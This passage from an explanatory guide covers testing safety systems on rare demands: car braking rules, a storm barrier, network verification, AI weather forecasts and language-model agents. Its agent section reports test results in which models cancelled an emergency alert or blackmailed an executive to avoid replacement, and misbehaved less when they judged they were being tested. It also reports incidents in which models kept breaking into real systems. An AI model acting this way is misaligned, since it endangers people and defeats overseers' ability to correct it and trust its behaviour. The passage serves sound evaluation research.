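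The near-demand tests cover two known causes of needless braking but can't give a wrong-act rate. They are also much narrower than the demand tests, which require a car to stop for other cars over a wide range of speeds and for pedestrians by day and by night. Both near-demand tests take place at one speed and in daylight. The test track must have no overhead bridges or signs, so a system that mistakes an overhead sign for an obstacle could still pass.

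A manufacturer could therefore meet the rule by making the system quick to brake and checking that it ignores steel plates and parked cars. Carmakers argued in Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) that such strict braking requirements would cause more mistaken activations. They have a commercial interest in weaker requirements, but wider near-demand tests would address the problem without relaxing the braking requirements.

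The deadline for most manufacturers to comply is still 1 September 2029. The US road safety agency proposed moving it to 2031 on 24 November 2026, but the change is not final, despite the title of the announcement, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency is also asking for data on needless braking. A court challenge by the carmakers' association had been on hold for more than a year when Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) reviewed the rule in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

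At Hoek van Holland, the water passes 2.5 m about once in two years and 3 m about once in ten. A decade brings about four storms between those levels, and the 6,282 simulated years contain about 2,500. These make good near-demands, but closing at 2.95 m would be only a minor mistake. Testers should add cases where closing would clearly be wrong, such as a gauge stuck at 3.5 m, a forecast that jumps for ten minutes and then drops back, or a swollen Rhine with only a small surge.

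Near-demands also reduce the number of tests needed. If they occur 0.4 times a year and the target is at most one wrong closure per century, the software can be allowed to order a wrong closure in 1 near-demand out of 40. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 119 near-demands without a wrong closure, instead of nearly 16 million ordinary decisions. This works only if wrong closures almost never begin in calm weather. A software fault could cause one on any day, so testers need separate evidence against that, such as a proof that the software can't order a closure while the forecast is low.

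### When no real data can check the simulator

A simulator is easiest to check with mild events, because records contain more of them. Van den Brink and de Goederen found that the simulated and measured intervals between high waters above 2 m agreed well. At 3 m, the ten recorded events were too few for a proper check. They also compared the simulated lowest air pressure of each year at Nordby in Denmark with measurements from 1874 to 1986, because a deep low there drives strong north-westerly winds over the North Sea. The simulated pressures were slightly too low, but the frequency of very deep lows fell with depth at the right rate. This is good evidence that the weather model can produce severe storms, but weaker evidence about how the sea responds to the strongest winds, for which the researchers suspected that their North Sea model underestimated the surge.

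Testers can also calculate how much it would matter if the simulator got the frequency of some kinds of storm wrong. If no kind of storm is more than *k* times as common in reality as in the simulation, the real pfd is at most *k* times the simulated one. With a *k* of 4, a simulated pfd of 1 in 4,000 would support a claim of 1 in 1,000. This calculation doesn't cover a type of storm that the simulator never produces, or a valve that sticks in reality but never in the simulation.

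The most severe storms make up too large a share of demands to leave out of the tests. With a scale of 0.26 m, about one demand in seven exceeds 3.50 m. If testers trusted the simulator only up to that level and counted every higher storm as a failure, they could not claim a pfd below 0.15.

A proof can partly make up for missing data. Suppose engineers prove that raising a forecast never changes the decision from "close" to "hold". If the software closes the barrier at a forecast of 3.50 m, it will then also close it at 4.50 m in otherwise identical conditions, even though nobody has measurements from such a storm. The plausibility check in the importance sampling example breaks this rule, and attempting the proof would reveal the violation. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the strength of the gates, because higher water puts more load on them. Their strength needs separate evidence from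 calculations and physical tests.

When no such check is possible, testers should claim only what happened in the simulation. They can report, for example, that the software closed the barrier in time in all 3,000 storms from a named version of the weather model, with levels up to 4.3 m. To turn this into a pfd for real storms, someone has to choose a value of *k* and defend it. If nobody can, the report should list the situations tested and the failures found, without a pfd. An assessor can still reject the system based on that list, because a single failure in a storm that experts consider realistic may be enough.

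## Verify a learned model that detects or forecasts the demand

It is easy to prove that a short written rule never changes its decision from "close" to "hold" when the forecast rises. A neural network has no such rule, because it computes its answer from numbers called weights, often millions of them, which training adjusts until the answers match a set of examples.

Even a network with a single input can go badly wrong. The following one is invented. It takes the forecast water level *R* in metres and computes

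score = 10 × max(0, *R* − 2.9) − 30 × max(0, *R* − 3.9) − 1.

The barrier closes if the score is zero or higher. Each "max" term is a *unit* that stays off until the water passes a certain level. At 3.00 m the score is 0 and at 3.30 m it is 3, so the barrier closes in both cases. If the highest water level in the training data was 3.80 m, the second unit was off in every example, so training never corrected its weight of −30. At 4.50 m the score is −3, so the barrier stays open.

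Average accuracy would not expose a fault like this. With about 700 high tides a year and one demand every ten years, a network that never closed the barrier would still be right for 99.986% of high tides.

The network's own confidence doesn't help either. Designers often turn a score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). At 3.30 m, this gives a 95% probability that the barrier should close. At 5.00 m, the probability is about two in a million, so the output looks most certain where there are no training data. A safeguard that refers uncertain cases to a person would not refer this one.

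### From missed signs to missed images

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a requirement for the network from the harm the system must prevent. Its example is a camera on an aircraft that looks for No Entry signs during taxiing and warns the crew when the aircraft approaches one. The pilots still watch for signs themselves, so a faulty warning counts as a "minor" failure, which is allowed once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree divides that allowance among the parts of the system. After an adjustment for passing two signs on an average flight, the network and its confirmation step must miss a sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

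The system examines twelve successive images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign when the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *m*, independently of the others, the probability of missing it altogether is

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, *i*) *m*^*i* (1 − *m*)^(12 − *i*), summed from *i* = 7 to 12,

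where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of twelve. This reaches 2 in 10,000 when *m* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings the result down to about 5 in 100,000. On this calculation, a network that fails on one image in ten is good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

The result depends heavily on successive images being independent, which they are not. At 30 knots, an aircraft 85 m from a sign covers about 46 m while the pilot reacts and another 20 m while braking. That leaves just over a second to recognise the sign, and twelve images taken in one second look much alike. If the network either detected the sign in all twelve or missed it in all twelve, the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the target.

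A milder dependence can also make the system fail the target. Suppose the sun shines into the camera on 1% of approaches, and the network then misses 70% of images. If it misses 9.4% of images on all other approaches, its average is still 10%, as required. But it misses seven or more images on about 88% of the approaches with the sun in the camera. Overall, the system misses nearly 9 signs in 1,000, about 44 times the target.

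Pai accepts that the images are correlated, but argues that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that testers must check them on realistic, correlated sequences. This works if testers check the requirement for whole signs. Checking only the requirement per image isn't enough, since the network in the sunlight example meets it.

Testing single images doesn't save much work either. Pai calculates that with 26,393 independent images, the measured miss rate would have a 99.9% probability of being within 0.012 of the true one. Neighbouring video frames don't count as independent, so each image must come from a separate approach to a sign. Testing the whole system at the same confidence would take about 34,500 approaches without a missed sign, and would require no assumptions about how the images in one approach are related.

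These figures also cover only wrong holds. Requiring five detections instead of six would let the network miss about 17% of images, but would make it easier for some other object to trigger a warning. Pai assumes that nothing in the scene resembles a No Entry sign and leaves false alarms to later work.

### Whether a test set can ever be large enough

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) argues that image test sets can't support strict targets. A camera could take at least 10⁴⁰⁰ different pictures of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, so any test set covers almost none of them.

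The precision of a random sample depends on how many images it contains, not on how many it leaves out, so that number is less of an obstacle than it seems. An opinion poll, similarly, needs no more people in a large country than in a small one. The stronger part of the argument is that nobody draws test images at random. Developers usually choose categories and fill them from search engines or their own photographs, which may include more sunny days than dark ones. The usual confidence formulas don't apply to such a collection, however large it is. Goldman and Tsotsos point to classifiers that performed much worse on new test sets that researchers had assembled in the same way as the originals.

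They allow an exception for a hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes for a year, if its X-rays change little from year to year. The collection can then serve as a random sample for that hospital, though not for others.

The runway system suggests how engineers could use this exception, although Pai did not write the paper as a reply. The network has to recognise one type of sign, from a taxiing aircraft, at a limited speed and distance. Engineers call a description of these permitted conditions an *operational design domain*. An airline could record every approach to a sign at the airports it serves, as the hospital keeps every X-ray. A monitor could then switch the system off when the camera image falls outside those conditions. The network's target can also be less strict because the pilots are looking too, and it is feasible to show a miss rate of one in 5,000 but not one in a billion.

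Each of these measures has a drawback. The system gives no protection in conditions that the designers exclude, and the monitor has to detect unusual images, which can be as hard as recognising the sign. Fog may hide the sign from both the camera and the pilots. Narrowing the conditions also works far better for a taxiing aircraft than for a storm surge barrier. An airline can tell crews not to rely on the camera in snow, but a barrier's designers can't exclude unusually severe storms, because the barrier was built to protect against them.

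### What a proof about a network covers

Goldman and Tsotsos recommend assessing how a model reaches its decisions instead of counting its correct answers. For a small network, mathematical proof can provide part of that assessment, because it covers every input in a stated range.

Suppose we want to prove that the invented network closes the barrier at every forecast from 3.00 to 6.00 m. A verification program splits the range according to which units are on:

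- From 3.00 to 3.90 m, only the first unit is on. The score is 10*R* − 30, which is never below zero.
- Above 3.90 m, both units are on. The score is 87 − 20*R*, which falls below zero above 4.35 m.

The program has proved that the barrier closes at every level from 3.00 to 4.35 m, and it can report 4.50 m as a counterexample. It found the fault without data from a storm that raised the water that high.

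The best-known real case is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed its very large table of advice into 45 neural networks, each with five inputs and 300 units. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. They found a counterexample to another property. The 300 units can be on or off in about 10⁹⁰ combinations, so the verifier has to rule out most of them without trying each one.

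ACAS Xu suits this method because its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can write down which situations call for a turn. They can't do that for the pixels of a photograph. Newer verification programs can handle some image networks with millions of weights, but they usually prove a weaker property called *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one known image don't change the network's output.

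The invented network shows that a model can be provably robust around one storm and still fail in another. For a recorded storm of 3.30 m, the network's score stays between 1 and 5 if the forecast changes by up to 20 cm either way, so its decision is robust around that storm. Yet it leaves the barrier open at 4.50 m. A network that never closed the barrier would be robust around every storm. Similarly, a proof that small changes in brightness don't affect the recognition of one photographed sign does not cover a sign half hidden by snow.

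Engineers can sometimes build the desired property into the network. If they allow only positive weights between the forecast and the score, a higher forecast can never lower the score, so the fault at 4.50 m cannot arise. This works for a small network that makes the final decision, but not for the weather model that produces the forecast, because a stronger wind may raise the water on one coast and lower it on another. The weather model also has far more inputs than the five of ACAS Xu, since a global map on a quarter-degree grid has more than a million points for each quantity.

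### AI forecasts of record-breaking weather

Physics-based weather models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. Learned models predict the next state of the weather from patterns in decades of past weather, and now have smaller average errors than physics-based models on most measures. A barrier depends on good forecasts of storms near or beyond the worst on record.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on weather in 2020 that broke local records from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each place and time separately. The learned models mostly did better than the European Centre's physics-based model, HRES, over the whole year, but HRES was more accurate on the records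 at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their severity, and the underestimate grew with the margin by which the weather broke the old record.

All three learned models give a single forecast, and training rewards them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If the water is equally likely to reach 2.70 m or 3.20 m, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 2.95 m, and anyone who later examines only the severe storms will find it 25 cm too low. Zhang and colleagues tried to allow for this selection effect by also selecting cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still performed better. But the average is the wrong forecast for the barrier whichever model produces it, because a rule that compares 2.95 m with 3.00 m keeps the barrier open despite a 50% chance of a demand.

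A barrier needs probabilities, which come from an *ensemble*, a set of runs that represents the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based one for 2022. It counts how many heat records were hotter than every run in the ensemble, at lead times of up to five days.

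| Ensemble | Runs | Heat records above every run |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 50 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 51 | 9–16% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 64 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 56 | 11–21% |

A system could do well on this count by predicting records too often. The researchers therefore also used the Brier score, which penalises false alarms as well as misses. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than that of the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, WeatherGen's was 21% better and the corrected physics-based ensemble's was 14% better. The results depended on the reference data, however. Against measurements from weather stations, the learned ensembles still did better, but 50–52% of records exceeded every one of their runs, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

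Storm surges depend on wind, for which the evidence is weaker. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022. For wind records two days ahead, three scored 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble, and a reduced version of GenCast scored 29% worse. For winds far beyond the old record, forecast ten days ahead, two of those three scored about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble. At that range, WeatherNext 2 gave such winds more than five times the probability that their actual frequency justified. The test contained only 200 cases of wind that extreme, many of them probably from the same storms. It also covered only land, on a grid with points about 170 km apart, so it did not include the North Sea winds that drive water towards Rotterdam.

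The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because Zhang and colleagues tested single forecasts and the two later studies tested ensembles. *Beyond the record* also repeats the comparison of single forecasts. It finds that the ranking for temperature can reverse depending on the reference data, while HRES still has smaller errors on observed wind records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same kind of statistical correction to all the single forecasts and finds that GraphCast and FuXi then provide the most information about extremes in most settings. Because that correction uses the test data, the result measures what the forecasts could offer after a good correction, not what users receive today.

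*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies and found that physics-based models still do better than learned ones on record-breaking events and on the peak strength of storms. In storm Poly, for example, a learned regional model missed the strongest winds near the centre. Almost all the review's evidence on record-breaking events comes from single forecasts. The largest and most consistent gains came from combining the two approaches, for instance by using a learned model to correct a physics-based one.

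### What the forecasts mean for closing the barrier

The best model depends partly on the costs of misses and false alarms. Messori and colleagues describe a comparison of the European Centre's learned model, AIFS, with HRES for extreme temperature and wind. HRES detected more of the extremes and was worth more where protection is cheap compared with the loss, while AIFS raised fewer false alarms and was worth more where protection is expensive. With the illustrative costs used earlier, an unneeded closure costs a thousandth as much as a flood, which favours HRES, although false alarms matter much more when the Rhine is swollen.

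The table of missed heat records also shows that a count of zero does not rule out an extreme event. About four in ten heat records occurred when no run of the uncorrected physics-based ensemble had predicted one. An operator who sees that none of 50 runs reaches 3.00 m may therefore be wrong to conclude that there is no danger. The proportion for storm surges may be quite different, and Rijkswaterstaat could measure it at lower water levels, where there are enough cases.

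Like the image networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained, the learned weather models tended to make errors on the same events. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because the weather models share training data. A learned ensemble and a physics-based one should share fewer errors, although both usually start from the same estimate of the current weather.

A learned model can also convert the wind forecast into a water level. Kristensen, Matuszak and colleagues (2026), in *Flo*, trained a network on 16 years of output from a physics-based surge model of the North Sea and neighbouring waters. They then ran both models on reconstructed winds for 2010–2018. Compared with readings from 98 tide gauges, the typical error was 12.4 cm for the network and 12.6 cm for the physics-based model. In storm Xaver in December 2013, which brought one of the highest surges in a century to part of the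 German coast, the two models differed by less than 20 cm everywhere. The researchers expect the network to handle surges far beyond its training data because it has learned the underlying physics, but they warn against generalising from one storm.

An error of 20 cm is small for a surge model but matters a lot for a closing rule. If every forecast were 20 cm too low, the barrier would in effect close at 3.20 m instead of 3.00 m. With the scale of 0.26 m for extreme levels at Hoek van Holland, about 54% of demands peak between those two levels, and the barrier would miss them. Even a steady error of 5 cm would make it miss more than one in six. The missed demands would be the mildest, but they would still count towards the pfd. In Xaver, the network's levels were lower than the physics-based model's in most places. Before using such a network, testers should therefore measure its average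 error in high surges separately, on storms from after the training period, and correct for it.

### What standards say about AI in safety functions

A designer can't yet rely on a general standard to decide whether a learned component is good enough. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the general standards for functional safety do not fully address AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes risks and methods for three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. It is a technical report and sets no requirements, so a supplier's claim to "comply with TR 5469" means little.

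Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to fill that gap. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page on the project, describes Part 1 as requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. A supplier would therefore still have to meet the reliability target those standards set. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

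Individual industries have gone further. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers the whole life of a learned component in a vehicle. ISO's summary lists safety requirements, the quality and completeness of the data, protective design measures, testing, and the evidence for an overall safety argument. In aviation, software approval depends on a strict development process. Pai expects regulators to demand numerical targets as well for learned components, but the industry's own guidelines for these components were still in preparation in 2025.

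For the barrier, the easiest arrangement to defend is to keep the existing decision rule and let the learned forecast only add closures. As in the "either of two" scheme, the forecast can then cause wrong closures but no additional failures to close. Testers can measure wrong closures in ordinary storms, and should separately examine storms that arrive when the Rhine is high.

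## Test a language-model agent on an action it should seldom take

Unlike a learned forecast, which only supplies a number to the barrier's closing rule, a *language-model agent* reads text and decides for itself what to do next, such as opening a file, running a program or sending a message. One example is the agent that handles a company's files and must alert the security desk to a planned attack. Other agents might have to stop a payment run when the figures make no sense, or call a person when a machine overheats. The right choice in nearly every task is to carry on, so the tests also need near-demands, such as threatening emails whose writers are joking or quoting a film.

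### Matched pairs that differ in one fact

If every attack in the test mentions explosives and every harmless file is an invoice, the agent can pass by looking for the word "explosives". To prevent this, the test can use *matched pairs* of scenarios, which are identical except for the fact that determines whether the action is right.

Suppose an agent reads a folder containing an employee's email that says, "Friday at ten, then. I'll block the east exit so nobody gets out that way." The folder also contains a safety officer's approval for an evacuation drill. If the approval is for that Friday at ten, the agent should not raise an alert. If it is for a Friday a month earlier, the agent should alert the security desk. An agent that reacts only to the threatening sentence will do the same thing in both cases and be wrong in one.

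Experts should judge each version without seeing the other. The agent also needs a fresh session for each version, because otherwise it could compare the two. With 200 pairs, the results might look like this:

| Alert in the attack version | Alert in the drill version | Result | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Both decisions right | 150 |
| Yes | Yes | Wrong act | 30 |
| No | No | Wrong hold | 16 |
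| No | Yes | Both errors | 4 |

This agent wrongly holds in 20 of 200 attack versions (10%) and wrongly acts in 34 of 200 drill versions (17%). It gets both decisions right in 75% of pairs. An agent that ignored the date and alerted at random would get both right in at most 25% of pairs, although half its individual decisions could be correct.

The 17% rate applies only to near-demands, and most files are nothing like the drill email. If one harmless file in 10,000 looks as alarming as that email, and the agent never sends an alert about the others, it will send about one needless alert per 59,000 files. That exceeds the limit of one per 100,000 suggested earlier for this agent.

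In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published tests close to this design, covering 16 models. In the most extreme scenario, an executive is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and an automatic alert has gone out to the emergency services. The agent can cancel alerts but is allowed to do so only for false alarms. It has a motive to cancel this one, because the executive is about to replace it with a model that has different goals.

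Cancelling the alert is a wrong hold because it keeps help away. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never did. In a control version, the agent had no conflict with the executive, and Anthropic left out any model that still cancelled more than 1% of alerts. The comparison shows that the conflict caused the cancellations, but not whether the agents can recognise a false alarm, because the emergency is real in both versions. A third version, in which the executive has already left the room, would test that.

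In other scenarios in the same study, agents wrongly sent reports that nobody had requested. An agent learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed the executive's wife, posing as an automatic security system and inventing a company policy that required the message. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole company.

The models chose to send these messages, but people had written the scenarios to leave them no harmless way to reach their goals, so the rates don't predict how often agents do this in real use. When the researchers removed both the threat to the agent and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Some near-demands for an alerting agent should give it something to gain from a false report, because neutral ones may never reveal this fault.

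### What repeated runs are worth

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same scenario can end differently each time. Testers often run each scenario many times and pool the results, but these runs are correlated because they share a scenario.

Suppose there are *k* scenarios with *m* runs each, and the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario have correlation ρ. The average failure rate is then as uncertain as if testers had made

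*n* = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 100 scenarios, 50 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5,000 / 25.5, or about 196. If none of the runs fails, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. Treating all 5,000 runs as independent would give 0.06%, a claim 25 times too strong.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | Upper limit after no failures |
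|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 196 | 1.5% |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 909 | 0.33% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.06% |

At this correlation, 100 scenarios can never give more information than 200 independent runs, no matter how often testers repeat them. Writing 400 more scenarios helps far more than repeating the first 100.

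An example shows where the 1.5% comes from. Suppose the agent fails half the time in 3% of all possible scenarios and never fails in the rest. Its average failure rate is then 1.5%, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is about 0.5. Fifty runs of a bad scenario would almost certainly expose it, but a random sample of 100 scenarios has a 4.8% chance of including no bad ones, in which case all 5,000 runs would succeed.

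If no run fails, testers can't estimate the correlation from the results. They can instead use an estimate from a similar agent that fails more often, or assume the worst case of 1, in which every run of a scenario ends the same way. In that worst case, the limit for 100 scenarios is 3.0%.

Repeating runs is still useful because it can reveal failures that a single run would miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used 313 harmful requests that models should refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, it gave harmful help with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each, it gave harmful help at least once for 74% of the requests.

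They also found that harmless rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The drill email should therefore appear in many wordings. Because these all share one plot, testers should group them when calculating the correlation.

### Forecasting from the worst scenarios in a small sample

An agent may read millions of files, far more than anyone can write test scenarios for. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small sample to estimate how bad the worst case will be in a much larger number. Their method relies on the fact that a query can have a measurable chance of causing a failure even if it hasn't caused one yet:

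1. Take a sample of queries, for example 1,000, and estimate for each the probability *p* that the model shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Keep the ten highest probabilities and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

The line is straight if the logarithm of *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the following invented example, the factor is two thirds, so the exponent goes from −6 to −4, −2.67 and −1.78.

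| Number of queries | Expected failure probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 queries with one run each would probably show no failures here. But a set of 100,000 queries would likely include one that makes the model fail about once in 60 runs.

The researchers tested their forecasts on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error across all the sample sizes they tried was larger, a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

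Another experiment is closer to an agent's work. The researchers wrote 100,000 *system prompts*, the standing instructions that give a model its role, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a harmful action, such as avoiding a shutdown. The forecast for the worst system prompt differed from the true probability by 0.05 on average. The researchers acknowledge that an agent partway through a long task may behave differently from a model answering such a question.

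The line depends on only ten queries, so one unusual query can shift the whole forecast. The largest deployments in the experiments were about 1,000 times the size of the sample. The method also assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the sample, and a new kind of file could break that assumption on the first day.

For the alerting agent, the method suits wrong acts (false alarms) better than wrong holds (missed attacks). The agent reads millions of harmless files, so it will encounter even very unusual ones, which may trigger false alarms. It may encounter only a few real attacks in its lifetime, so its average performance on those matters more than its performance on the worst attack in 100,000.

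### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in a reasonable number of runs. They gave three very small models, with one, two and four layers, random sequences of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. They tried to estimate how often each model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next.

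The correct probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight input types. The tokens chosen for the test had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The estimation methods were allowed only 65,536 runs, so counting how often a token appeared would almost always have given zero.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, with a search for inputs that make the chosen token more likely. Another, called quadratic logit decomposition, needs no such search. It records the numbers inside the model just before the output and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token.

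Importance sampling was more accurate on average, and both approaches were more accurate than simple counting. But a search can fail completely. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code derived from the input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, although the probability of that code is easy to calculate. An agent that failed only when it read a secret password would be hard to test by search for the same reason.

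The experiments were much simpler than an agent deciding whether to raise an alarm. They covered one token at a time, always took the model's top choice, and used inputs whose tokens were independent, unlike those in a real email. Wu and Hilton point out that a second model can reduce a more complex behaviour to one token by judging the output and answering yes or no. The estimate would then include the second model's mistakes.

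Parulekar and Liu (2026) continued this work on small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the artificial records tended to give estimates that were too high. Their own method, which applies splitting to the numbers inside the model, did best on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the artificial records could do better because they erred on the high side. Someone checking for missed attacks may prefer that bias, but it could also lead a company to reject a good agent.

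Other successors work with larger models but answer a narrower question. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of a harmful answer to one given request. They use importance sampling, altering the model's internal values to make harmful answers more common. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting and could measure probabilities of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and devotes more runs to half-finished answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event, much as splitting does.

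Testers who can't see inside a model have fewer options. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models use extreme amounts of computing resources, in ten open models and two leading commercial ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the agent so that forecasts of its rare failures become more accurate. None of these methods has yet shown how often an agent misses a demand over a long task, so testers still need many separate scenarios.

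### Why a rare demand looks like a test

All these numbers assume that the agent behaves the same in tests as in real use. There is reason to doubt this for rare demands, because an agent may meet them mostly in tests and so could guess that it is being tested. Suppose an agent handles a billion tasks, a million of which are tests, and that one test in 100 contains a planned attack but only one real task in a million does. The agent then meets 10,000 invented attacks and about 1,000 real ones. Even if the tests were perfect copies of real work, an agent that guessed "test" whenever it found an attack would be right ten times out of eleven.

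An agent's guess that it is being tested doesn't justify ignoring the attack, because an alert during a test harms nobody. Even if the alert did as much harm as a real false alarm, it would still meet the cost threshold as long as missing an attack was more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. But an agent may instead raise the alarm because it thinks the examiners want it to, or do nothing because it thinks nobody is in danger. The test could therefore overstate or understate how well the agent would perform in real use.

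Models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score was the probability that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. An earlier study by Needham and others found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

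The question itself may make a model look for signs of a test, so these scores don't show how often models suspect a test unprompted. The scores also depend on which real records are used. All the models judged records written by Claude models to be more natural than others, and which model wrote a record explained 11% of the variation in scores. There is also evidence that doesn't depend on asking. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that signals inside all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7.

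### Whether the belief changes what the agent does

Anthropic tested this in the blackmail scenario by telling Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test or in real use. The model wrote that the situation was a test in 64.8% of 500 runs and real in 21.4%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it called real and in 6.5% of those it called a test.

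If the belief caused the difference, a test that the model recognised as a test would understate the danger by a factor of more than eight. The experiment can't show that it did, because the researchers didn't control what the model believed. Something else in its reasoning may have led it both to call the situation real and to choose blackmail. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision. The figures are for a model from 2025, and the Anthropic science blog reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests since then.

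Agents can also mistake a real situation for a test. In 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. They should have stopped, but in most runs they carried on.

Investigators restarted the models from chosen points in the records and changed the evidence they saw, which is another way to make matched pairs. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. Clearer signs that they were real hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack,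 the model went ahead much less often.

The two models therefore stopped in response to different facts, which a single pair would not have revealed. Anthropic at first took the models' statements as evidence that they believed they were in a simulation, but later called that conclusion too strong. Testers should judge an agent by how its actions change between the two versions, and treat its explanation as weaker evidence.

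### Tests built from real work

Starting from real conversations can make tests harder for a model to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took recent conversations from users who let their data be used to improve models and removed identifying information. They then deleted the old model's last answer and had the new model write one. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

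The simulated conversations looked real to the models. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

The researchers also used the simulations to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur in real use. Where they could compare the simulations with OpenAI's usual difficult prompts, and the frequency changed by at least half between models, the simulations correctly predicted a rise or fall in 92% of cases and the prompts in 54%. The predicted frequencies were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most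 of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

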